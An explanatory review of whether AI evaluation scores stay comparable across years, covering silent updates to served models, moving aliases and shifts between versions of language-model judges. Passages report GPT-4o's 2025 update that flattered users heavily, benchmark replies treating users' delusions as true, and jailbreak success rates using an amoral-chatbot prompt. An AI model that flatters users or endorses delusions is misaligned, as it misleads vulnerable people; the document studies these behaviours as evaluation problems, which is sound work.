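# Silent updates to API-served models and language-model judges: can evaluation scores be compared across years?

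## What makes two scores from different years comparable?

Evaluators test a language model by giving it a set of questions and scoring its answers. If each question has one right answer, a short program can score the answers. Open-ended tasks, such as giving medical advice or declining a dangerous request, have no answer key, so evaluators often use a second language model, called the judge, to do the grading. The judge marks each answer against a written rubric or picks the better of two answers. Both models often run on a company's servers, and the evaluator reaches them through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send text to each other. The company can change either model without changing the model's name, or withdraw it altogether.

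Suppose such an evaluation gives a model 70 points out of 100 one year and 74 the next, and the evaluation and the model have both kept their names. Whether the higher score shows that the model improved depends on how each score was produced.

### From a question to an average

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat a judged score as the output of a pipeline. The evaluator sends a test question to the served model, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. The model returns an answer, which the evaluator stores. A program then inserts the question and stored answer into the judge prompt, a template that also contains the rubric and the required verdict format. The judge replies, code called a parser extracts the grade, and the evaluation averages the grades.

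How results are recorded and combined can also change a score. In one of their experiments, Yang and colleagues let two judges debate, and their code recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. They had kept no log of those failures, so they could not say how much of the large shifts they measured came from the debate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of harmful requests on which an attempt to get round a model's safeguards works. Published studies use the term both for the success rate of a single attempt and for the chance of at least one success in many attempts. If a single attempt on some request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

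An average also lets gains cancel out losses, as *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) points out in a study of moves between versions of commercial models. On a test of 100 pass-or-fail questions, a rise from 70 to 74 could mean that the new version passes four questions the old one failed and loses none, or that it gains fourteen and loses ten.

The evaluator can keep exact copies of the questions, settings, judge prompt, parser and averaging rule, and reuse them a year later. The evaluator cannot copy a model that runs on someone else's servers, and so can identify the served model and the judge mainly by name.

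### Names, versions and noise

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can request by its own identifier, often a name with a date in it, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what model providers disclose, gives the example of deepseek-chat, an alias for which DeepSeek documented ten releases in nineteen months. A test run on deepseek-chat at the start and again at the end of that period would produce scores for two different models under the same name.

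DeepSeek published those changes in its release notes. A silent update, by contrast, is a change in a served system's behaviour that the provider does not disclose with a named version and an effective date. Nearly all the measured shifts in judges come from version changes that providers announced or from changes that researchers staged. The "silent version bump" in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), for example, is an experimental swap of one named Gemini model for another. Such an experiment can measure how a swap affects scores, but not how often providers make one without notice.

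Drift is the wider term for any change over time in how a model answers, or a judge scores, the same inputs. To be detectable, it must be larger than same-version noise, the disagreement between repeated runs of one unchanged model or judge on the same inputs. Much of that noise arises because models choose words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise, but Abraham and Bucknall caution that it does not keep the same snapshot in service. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* also lists numerical rounding and expert routing (the way some models send each piece of text to a few of their sub-networks) among the causes of diverging answers.

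The noise between runs can be substantial. If a model had a 70% chance of passing each of 100 questions, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The true figure is lower because models pass or fail most real questions more consistently than that, but an evaluator who has run the test only once each year cannot tell how much lower.

### The layers of a served system

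The word "model" covers a good deal of machinery. Abraham and Bucknall divide the changes a provider can make after release into three layers.

The model layer includes the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, and the numerical precision at which a host runs them. Lower precision saves memory but can alter the answers. The hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per weight. Groq, a competitor, serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

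The system layer is everything that surrounds the weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), safety classifiers that screen requests or answers, routing rules that determine which model handles a request, search tools, and limits on computation. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API serves the same models without that filter. A safety test run on both would compare two different systems, even though they share the same weights.

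The surface is the place where a user meets the model, and a chat product can behave differently from an API. Abraham and Bucknall found seven providers that run both, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot serves its chatbot. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and the company reverted it on April 20. The API and the model weights were not affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A test of the product that week could have recorded the decline that users noticed, even though the weights had not changed, while a test of the API would have missed it.

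Developers attach such warnings to their own figures. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 model, says that performance in production may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

A judge behind an API has the same layers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, limits its claims to hosted endpoints, meaning the weights and serving machinery together, because it could not separate the two from outside. The model name returned with each API reply does not prove what produced the reply, since that name is, as Abraham and Bucknall note, the provider's own assertion.

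### Splitting a rise of four points

If the evaluator in the example with scores of 70 and 74 has kept last year's answers and can still call last year's judge, each judge can score both years' answers, which gives four scores. The figures in this table are invented and don't include noise.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 70 | 64 |
| New answers | 78 | 74 |

The published scores are the 70 at the top left and the 74 at the bottom right. This reported rise of 4 can be split into a model gain and a judge shift in two ways. If the answers change first, the old judge's score rises from 70 to 78, a model gain of 8, and changing the judge then lowers it to 74, a judge shift of −4. If the judge changes first, the score for the old answers falls from 70 to 64, a judge shift of −6, and changing the answers then raises it to 74, a model gain of 10.

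They differ on the parts because the new judge lowers the old answers' scores by 6 points and the new answers' scores by 4. If it lowered both by the same amount, the order would make no difference.

Uneven strictness is what one should expect, and a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for attack success rates makes it plain. Let α be the true share of acceptable answers. A judge that passes a share t of the acceptable answers and a share f of the unacceptable ones will on average report

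score = t × α + f × (1 − α).

A new judge has a different t and f, and how much this changes the score depends on α, or how good the answers were. Suppose the new judge in the table makes no mistakes, so that 64 of every 100 answers from the old model and 74 of every 100 from the new one are acceptable. To produce its scores, the old judge would have passed 98.8% of the acceptable answers and 18.8% of the unacceptable ones. At those rates, it passed nearly 7 of the old model's 36 unacceptable answers and nearly 5 of the new model's 26, and it wrongly failed about one acceptable answer in each set. Switching to the new judge therefore lowers the better model's score less, because fewer of its passes were undeserved.

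On that account, the true gain is 10. But the same four scores could arise if the old judge was accurate and the new one marked down a style that the old model often used, in which case the true gain would be 8. Taking the midpoint, 9 for the model and −5 for the judge, is a convention that doesn't show which account is correct. Finding out requires answers whose quality is known from another source, such as human graders.

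An evaluator who has only the 70 and the 74 can tell only that the effects add up to 4 points. The scores fit the table above, but they fit equally well a model that did not improve and a judge that became 4 points more lenient, or a model that lost 4 points and a judge that became 8 points more lenient. Yang and colleagues call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity. Li describes the same problem at a company that monitors its product with a judge. When the score falls, the staff cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge changed, so they may withdraw a good product or approve a faulty one.

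Published tables contain such gaps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the new model with an earlier one, deep research, on a multilingual test. OpenAI had made the grader stricter since scoring deep research but left the earlier scores unchanged. It noted that deep research would score around 3% lower in each language under the new grader. This estimate roughly fills in the top right cell of the table, old answers under the new judge. Without it, readers would have underestimated the new model's gain.

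### Levels, rankings and trends

How much has to stay fixed depends on what someone wants to claim. "The model refuses 95% of harmful requests" is a claim about an absolute level. It holds only if the judge draws the line between refusing and complying where the reader would, and the test requests resemble the ones the reader cares about. A judge that is uniformly 5 points stricter would lower the 95% to 90%. A different set of requests can also change the score. On illicit but non-violent requests, ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 on OpenAI's older test set and 0.826 on a harder one modelled on real conversations.

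A ranking made on one date has looser requirements in this respect, because if one judge grades every model, its severity (how low or high it scores on average) affects all of them, and an equal shift doesn't change their order. For example, a single panel of judges produces all the results within each version of the multilingual leaderboard *M-GATE* (2026), and scores are comparable within that version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) likewise takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of the earlier models, so they may differ slightly from the figures OpenAI published at launch.

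Using the same judge for two systems does not guarantee a fair ranking, however. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the real successes against the first system and reports 16% of the failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. It therefore undercounts successes against the first system and overcounts them against the second.

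Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, set out which changes in a judge threaten which claims. They write the score that version v of a judge gives to an object x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v),

where z(x) stands for the object's standing on each criterion (soundness or novelty, say), w_v for the weight that the judge puts on each, b_v for a constant offset, and g_v for the step that turns the total into a grade. If only the offset moves, levels change and the order survives. If the weights move, some pairs of objects trade places, and no conversion of the old scores can put them back. If g_v flattens, nearly everything gets the same grade and even a ranking on one date becomes worthless.

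Scores from different years can show a trend even if the judge is wrong, within limits, as long as it is always wrong in the same way. A judge that is always 5 points too harsh still shows which way a model is moving. An unrecorded change to the test or the judge between two dates makes the trend unreliable, and that change may look trivial. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, found large and unexplained falls in the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds between 1984 and 1986. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that the likely cause was that the assessors had put the 1984 questions in a different context. A re-analysis left only a slight decline, which officials still did not fully understand, and the researchers concluded: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The programme became far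 more cautious about changes that seemed minor, according to Zwick (1992).

Human graders can also change without any record of it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose within the votes of the same person. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

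Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that voters' standards rose. A voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below some threshold of acceptability, but that threshold plays no direct part in choosing between the two. Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. These figures show that an absolute measure can become misleading while a relative one stays reliable, but they don't measure how fast a language-model judge drifts, because the voters were people.

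## How much have models served under an unchanged name changed?

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. Most later work on this question starts from their comparison.

OpenAI's API offered the versions as separate snapshots, and the researchers requested each one by name. They compared disclosed versions, so they did not detect a silent update. The model changed under an unchanged name only for customers who used the alias.

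### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The final version of the paper covers eight tasks. GPT-4 scored as follows.

| Task | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, step by step | Correct counts | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
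| Programming exercises (50) | Code accepted as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Research questions, using a Wikipedia search agent | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | about 25% | 27.4% |

GPT-4 did worse on four tasks, did better on two, and answered less often on the other two. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. It answered 8% of the sensitive questions in June, up from 2%, and did better at counting happy numbers, but its exact-match rate with the search agent fell by almost 9 percentage points.

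On the medical exam, gains and losses in correct answers partly cancelled out. GPT-4's score fell about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers differed between the two versions. GPT-3.5's score fell only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers differed.

Some of that disagreement would have appeared without any change of version. Chen and colleagues measured this on the opinion poll, where GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions changed, almost four times the larger of those figures. Few studies include such a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies that followed models over time, including this one, and notes that none states the smallest change it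 could have detected.

### Why the first version gave 97.6% and 2.4%

The table above omits the figures that made the paper famous and led to headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%.

All 500 numbers in that first test were prime, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always printed "no" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes and fell in the same range as the original primes. They left out any number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit.

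The March version of GPT-4 almost always called the number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and were guessing. Even the long, careful-looking answers from March left out the necessary calculations. In one, GPT-4 listed the primes up to 139 that might divide 19,997 and said that none of them did, without carrying out any division.

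In the final version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy was 84.0% for the March snapshot and 51.1% for the June snapshot. If the results on the primes were unchanged from the first version, the March snapshot classified 352 of the 500 composites correctly, or about 70%, and the June snapshot classified 499 correctly. The June snapshot's overall accuracy is close to the 50% a model would get by answering "composite" every time.

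The 70% is harder to reconcile with the claim that the March snapshot was only guessing. It distinguished many of these composites from primes, although it failed on nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's. Those may have been harder, because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a small factor.

Between the same two snapshots, GPT-4's score thus fell by 95 points on primes alone and by 33 points on Chen and colleagues' mixture. It would have hardly fallen on an equal mixture of primes and Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, because a model that nearly always answers "prime" and one that nearly always answers "composite" both score about 50%. GPT-4's answers changed drastically in every case, but how much its score changed depended on which numbers the researchers had picked.

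### When the parser decides the direction

The programming result has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website that sets programming problems and checks solutions automatically, and told them to return only the code. In June both models tended to wrap the code in the marks that chat windows use to display it. LeetCode's checker could not run code with those marks, so it rejected the whole answer.

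In their reply to the first version, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. For the final version, the researchers checked this by removing any text that was not code and submitting the rest.

| Share of exercises passed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as returned | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, as returned | 22% | 2% |
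| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's score fell 42 points or rose 18, depending on a few lines of the evaluator's code. The fall is too large to be explained by luck, but the rise is less certain. It amounts to nine more solutions on 50 exercises, and luck could account for some of them.

Parsing could also make a model appear to improve. The Wikipedia agent ran on LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, and required every reply to be in a set format. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not use that format, so the agent returned an error message. At least part of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore come from better formatting rather than better research.

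Formatting explains only part of the change. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to both remove quotation marks from a sentence and add a comma to each word, its success rate fell by 24 points between March and June, while its success rate on single instructions of this kind changed by at most 4 points. They consider a decline in following instructions a main cause of GPT-4's drift.

Whether GPT-4 got better or worse at counting happy numbers between March and June depended on the wording of the prompt. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, because the June version usually answered that there was only one happy number in the range. Without that request, accuracy rose from 27% to 32%.

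### Changed behaviour or lost ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply distinguishes between what a model can do and what it does in response to a given prompt. Models acquire their abilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Companies then regularly fine-tune them, which is cheaper and shapes how they respond, and can bring out an ability or suppress it. Behaviour should therefore vary a good deal between updates while abilities stay much the same, and nothing in the first version of the paper contradicted that. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised this as "Slightly different prompts needed to elicit capability."

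Their reply refutes the claim that the paper had shown GPT-4 becoming less able. Many people also thought the paper supported a rumour that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save on computing costs, and the reply removes that support too. OpenAI had denied the rumour, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

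But a lack of evidence that an ability is gone doesn't show that the model still has it. Showing that requires a way to elicit the ability. Removing the extra text does this for the programming exercises. For the happy numbers, it would take a prompt that brings the June version back to around 84%, and neither of the two prompts Chen and colleagues tried comes close.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right on every point, the March and June scores would not be comparable as measures of programming skill. A score series keeps the prompt and the parser the same, so anyone reading it would have taken the drop from 52% to 10% for a decline in that skill. The evaluator could repair the parser in June, but the June score would then come from a different test. To compare it with March, the evaluator would have to run the March answers through the new parser too, and would need either to have kept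 them or to still have access to the March snapshot. A repaired prompt would need new answers from the old snapshot, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months at the time. They also say that users whose prompts stop working will find little comfort in the model still having the ability.

The distinction between capability and behaviour doesn't help with many safety tests, because they measure behaviour. Chen and colleagues put their sensitive questions to GPT-4 a second time inside a well-known jailbreak prompt that has the model play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. The June version presumably contained as much knowledge as the March one, but it was considerably harder to misuse, so a safety score from March would no longer have described the model that users of the alias were getting.

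### Aliases that moved

A more recent case is gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it in early October 2025 and compared their results with the public benchmark SpiralBench's results from mid-August, shortly after GPT-5 came out.

In each 20-turn test conversation, another language model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user who, for example, is drawn to conspiracy theories or shows the first signs of mania. GPT-5 then judges each reply, marking harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. It rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

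On the 14 opening prompts used in both sets of tests, the August model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed.

Changes in the test itself are unlikely to explain the reversal, because Kirgis and colleagues also tested chatgpt-4o-latest, the corresponding alias for an older model, and its results were roughly the same on both dates. A change in the judge or the simulated user would have had to affect only one of the two models. The size of the reversal is less certain, because it is based on 14 conversations per date and the August and October tests were separate efforts. Two human graders also marked the October conversations, and by their average scores the helpful behaviour was about 2.6 times as strong as the harmful, not ten times. No human graded the August conversations for the study.

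OpenAI had said that the alias would follow ChatGPT, so it had not promised users a fixed model. From two tests, the researchers could not establish which update caused the reversal or whether it happened all at once. They conclude that such changes make the benchmarking of models for safety "practically for naught". This conclusion goes further than their results, because the other alias they tested hardly changed.

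These aliases also did not match the product they were meant to represent. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants hold the same kind of conversations on ChatGPT's website, pasting in each message by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it was 40 times as likely to direct the user to outside help on the website as through the API. A series of scores that switched between the API and the website would show a large change even if OpenAI had updated nothing.

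DeepSeek's deepseek-chat has the best-documented history of any alias here, with ten releases in nineteen months. Two tests a year apart would typically have five or six releases between them. Abraham and Bucknall add that when DeepSeek upgraded deepseek-chat and a second name, deepseek-coder, to DeepSeek V2.5, it kept both names so that older software would still work. From then on, a benchmark that listed the two names separately would have been comparing a model with itself. The release notes show how often the model changed, but not how much its answers changed each time.

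A model can also change and change back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users so heavily that many called it unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week and published an explanation, according to a timeline by Kirgis and colleagues. A yearly test would almost certainly have missed that week, and a score from that week would have described a version that was withdrawn within days.

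### Names that looked fixed

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested over 13 months how well requesting a specific version avoids these problems. A model reads a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then outputs a decision on whether to invest and an amount in euros. The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. Each run has 5,400 requests, and a program extracts the amounts, so the task needs no judge.

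One of the models was Google's gemini-3.7-flash, whose name includes a version number. On October 8, 2026, Google announced in the changelog on its website that requests for this model would now go to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name continued to work, and the model's replies did not include the notice.

Facchini had tested version 3.7 in September and tested 3.8, under its own name, ten days after the redirect. Both versions offered more money to founders from elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) than to those from less prestigious ones. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations for the old version and 0.61 for the new one. Anyone who had left the old name in their code would presumably have seen the gap grow by about half after the redirect.

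The closest thing to a silent update under a dated name is a change in the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Facchini ran it on September 14, 2025, and again exactly a year later with byte-identical prompts. The model's offers favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations (16,950 euros) in the first run and 0.37 (12,966 euros) in the second. In the first run, it also offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names, but this difference was gone in the second.

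The strength of this evidence depends on whether the sample is taken to be the 5,400 requests or the 36 founder names used in them. A finding about names should hold for names beyond those 36, so Facchini ran a stricter test that treats the names as the sample. Taken together, the nine effects in the study differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect did after a correction for making nine comparisons. The pattern changed, but the study cannot identify with confidence which part of it did.

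A third run, five weeks after the second, produced almost the same results, with a university gap of 0.38. This makes it less likely that the difference over the year was ordinary variation between runs, although a single repeat is limited evidence. In 2025 the researcher's software did not save the model name that the API returned, and OpenAI's billing history no longer went back far enough to confirm it, so the only evidence of which model answered is the code used at the time.

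Even if the change is real, its cause is unknown. Facchini could not tell from the answers whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name.

### The same weights, served differently

According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and this can change the output of the same model. Such a change could explain the gpt-4.1 result, but the documentation gives no date for one during the year in question.

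Anthropic did date one of its changes. Facchini found in the company's documents that its model Fable 5 returned to service on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and the same weights. A test of how often the service refuses requests could give different results before and after that date, though Facchini did not measure the effect. The prompt change that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 also left the model's weights unchanged.

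Another Anthropic model, claude-fable-5-1, changed more clearly than gpt-4.1 and in much less time. Its preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations between September and October 2026, and the difference held up under the stricter test by name. The service may have been different in October. The first fifth of that run took 48 minutes and the other four fifths took only 18, and the amounts the model offered in response to identical prompts varied much more than in September. No announcement explains these differences.

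Such differences are not always evidence of drift. The university gap for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol halved over the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had moved almost as far within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini attributes the five-week change to the model's instability and does not count it as drift.

### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

The table sorts the cases by what changed and by what the provider told its users.

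| Model and period | What changed | Notice to users | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Snapshot behind an alias | Separate dated snapshots | 84% to 51% on primes and composites |
| gpt-5-chat-latest, August to October 2025 | Probably the snapshot behind an alias | A general statement that the alias follows ChatGPT | Balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed |
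| deepseek-chat, nineteen months from May 2024 | Model behind an alias | Release notes | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Model update, withdrawn after a week | Explanation after complaints | None |
| gemini-3.7-flash, October 2026 | Model behind a version number | Changelog | University gap of 0.41 to 0.61 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | Safety filter | Dated notice | None |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, September 2025 to September 2026 | Unknown | No dated notice of a change | University gap of 0.47 to 0.37 |
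| claude-fable-5-1, September to October 2026 | Unknown | No dated notice of a change | University gap of 0.71 to 0.88 |

The providers documented most of these changes somewhere, though a customer who saw only the model's replies would not have known. The gpt-4.1 and claude-fable-5-1 results are the best candidates for silent updates, but their causes are unknown, so neither is proven. Whether the reversal in gpt-5-chat-latest is also a candidate depends on what OpenAI announced between August and October 2025.

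A list like this cannot show how often served models change without notice. It includes cases because users complained, a provider published a note, or a researcher happened to test a model twice. A model that stays the same for a year attracts much less attention. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many models were watched and for how long. The tests also differ so much in what they can detect that one might have missed a change that another found.

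Facchini's five-week comparison comes closest to such a count. It covers five models that kept the same name and had no announced replacement. Three showed no change that was significant after the statistical corrections, gpt-5.6-sol showed one only under the looser test, and claude-fable-5-1 changed clearly. With one clear change in five, a 95% confidence interval for the true share of served models that changed would run from about 0.5% to 72% even if the five were a random sample, which they were not. The task also measured little beyond bias in a single kind of decision.

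Testing the same models more often would narrow that range. It would also catch changes that come and go between two annual tests, as GPT-4o's did. But estimating the rate of silent change requires records of both what providers announced and how their models behaved. Abraham and Bucknall surveyed disclosure practices at one point in time. They leave comparing deployed changes with public records to future work, which they say would require continuous, long-term monitoring of providers' APIs, changelogs and archives.

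## How far do scores move when the judge is replaced by a newer version?

A provider can update, redirect or withdraw a judge in all the ways just described. Researchers can find out in advance how much this would matter by having two versions of the judge grade the same stored answers.

Providers announced nearly all the replacements that researchers have studied, so the results show how far a silent replacement could move a score, but not how often silent replacements happen.

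### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most detailed comparison is *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 preprint by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher. It uses 2,377 essays written by school students, so the judges are the only models involved. Of these essays, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The ENEM rubric scores five competencies from 0 to 200 points each, in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1000. The other 1,400 are in English and come from a public collection in which two trained people scored every essay.

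Sunkavalli accessed all twelve judges through Amazon Bedrock. The judges include several versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama. Each judge graded each essay three times with the same rubric prompt, except that Sonnet 4 graded only the Portuguese essays. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

He wrote down his hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, and amended them once, before computing any of the main results. The record is in his own version-control system, so outsiders can't independently verify the date.

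On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human average, and the strictest, Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. The human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the graders, so Sonnet 4.6 may not be 189 points too strict. The 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

Trained human raters differ much less than the judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores were within about 1% of the score range of each other, while the strictest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% apart. The extremes are bound to look further apart among eleven judges than between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans'.

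### Why a correlation cannot show severity

People choosing a judge often look at how well its scores correlate with human scores. The twelve judges are nearly interchangeable by that measure, with correlations between .47 and .56 on the ENEM essays.

A correlation compares each score with the average of its own set. It is high if the essays that the judge puts above its own average are also the ones that people put above theirs. If J stands for the judge's scores, H for the human scores and c for any constant, then

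corr(J + c, H) = corr(J, H).

Subtracting 219 points from every essay's score would not change a judge's correlation with the human scores. Llama 3.3 scores essays 30 points above the humans and has a correlation of .50, while Sonnet 4.6 scores them 189 points below and has a correlation of .53. Someone who picked the judge with the highest correlation would choose Opus 4.6, which scores essays 147 points below the humans.

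Quadratically weighted kappa, another common statistic, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A constant offset lowers it, but so do scattered disagreements about individual essays, and a low kappa doesn't show whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient.

### Five changes of version

The panel contained five pairs of older and newer models. The table gives each judge's average on the ENEM essays relative to the human average. A negative shift means that the newer version is stricter.

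| Change of judge | Older version | Newer version | Shift | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | .51 to .51 | .32 to .36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | .51 to .53 | .36 to .25 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | .55 to .56 | .36 to .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | .47 to .50 | .18 to .33 |
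| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 | −40 | −71 | .50 to .53 | .38 to .38 |

(Two of the shifts differ by a point from the averages beside them because of rounding.)

Random variation within a version can't account for these shifts. When one judge graded the same essay repeatedly, its total typically varied by about 43 points, but averaged over three gradings of 977 essays, that variation shrinks to less than a point. Sunkavalli also ran a test that allows for having made five comparisons. If two versions were interchangeable, the newer one would be as likely to score a given essay higher as lower, so he randomly flipped the signs of the essay-by-essay differences many times and recorded the largest average shift among the five pairs each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of these chance results.

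If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the average score would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. That drop is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. The correlation with human graders would rise slightly.

The direction of the change is not predictable either. Three of the newer versions were stricter and two were more lenient, and the two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions. Zhang and Yang also found that newer judges in three other model families were not reliably stricter or more lenient.

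The direction of the shift can depend on the essays. On the English ones, Sonnet 4.5 scored on average 21.7% of the score range below the humans and Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.4% below, so the update that made the judge much stricter in Portuguese made it slightly more lenient in English. Each of the other three pairs with English data shifted in the same direction in both languages, though by different amounts. Sunkavalli did not test these English differences for significance, but they are still a good reason not to measure a judge's shift on one task and use it to correct scores on another.

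### Two hypotheses that failed

Sunkavalli had expected new versions to change severity while agreement with humans stayed the same, which he called silent drift. He meant a shift that agreement statistics miss, not an undisclosed update. To confirm it, a pair had to show a shift in severity and a change in kappa demonstrably smaller than .02 in either direction. None of the five pairs met both conditions. In four, the 90% confidence interval for the change in kappa excluded zero, so agreement had changed as well. For the Llama pair, the interval ran from −.013 to +.030, so it neither established a change in agreement nor ruled out one larger than .02.

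An evaluator who tracked kappa would often have had some warning, but the amount of warning varied widely. Nova's kappa nearly doubled. Opus's probably fell by between .001 and .021, which few people would notice on a dashboard.

The table suggests why. In all the pairs where kappa clearly changed, it rose when the new version's average was closer to the humans' and fell when it was further away. Llama's average went from 30 points above the humans' to 40 points below, which is about the same distance, and its kappa hardly changed although its scores dropped by 71 points. An agreement check is likely to be worst at detecting this kind of change, where a judge goes from somewhat too lenient to somewhat too harsh.

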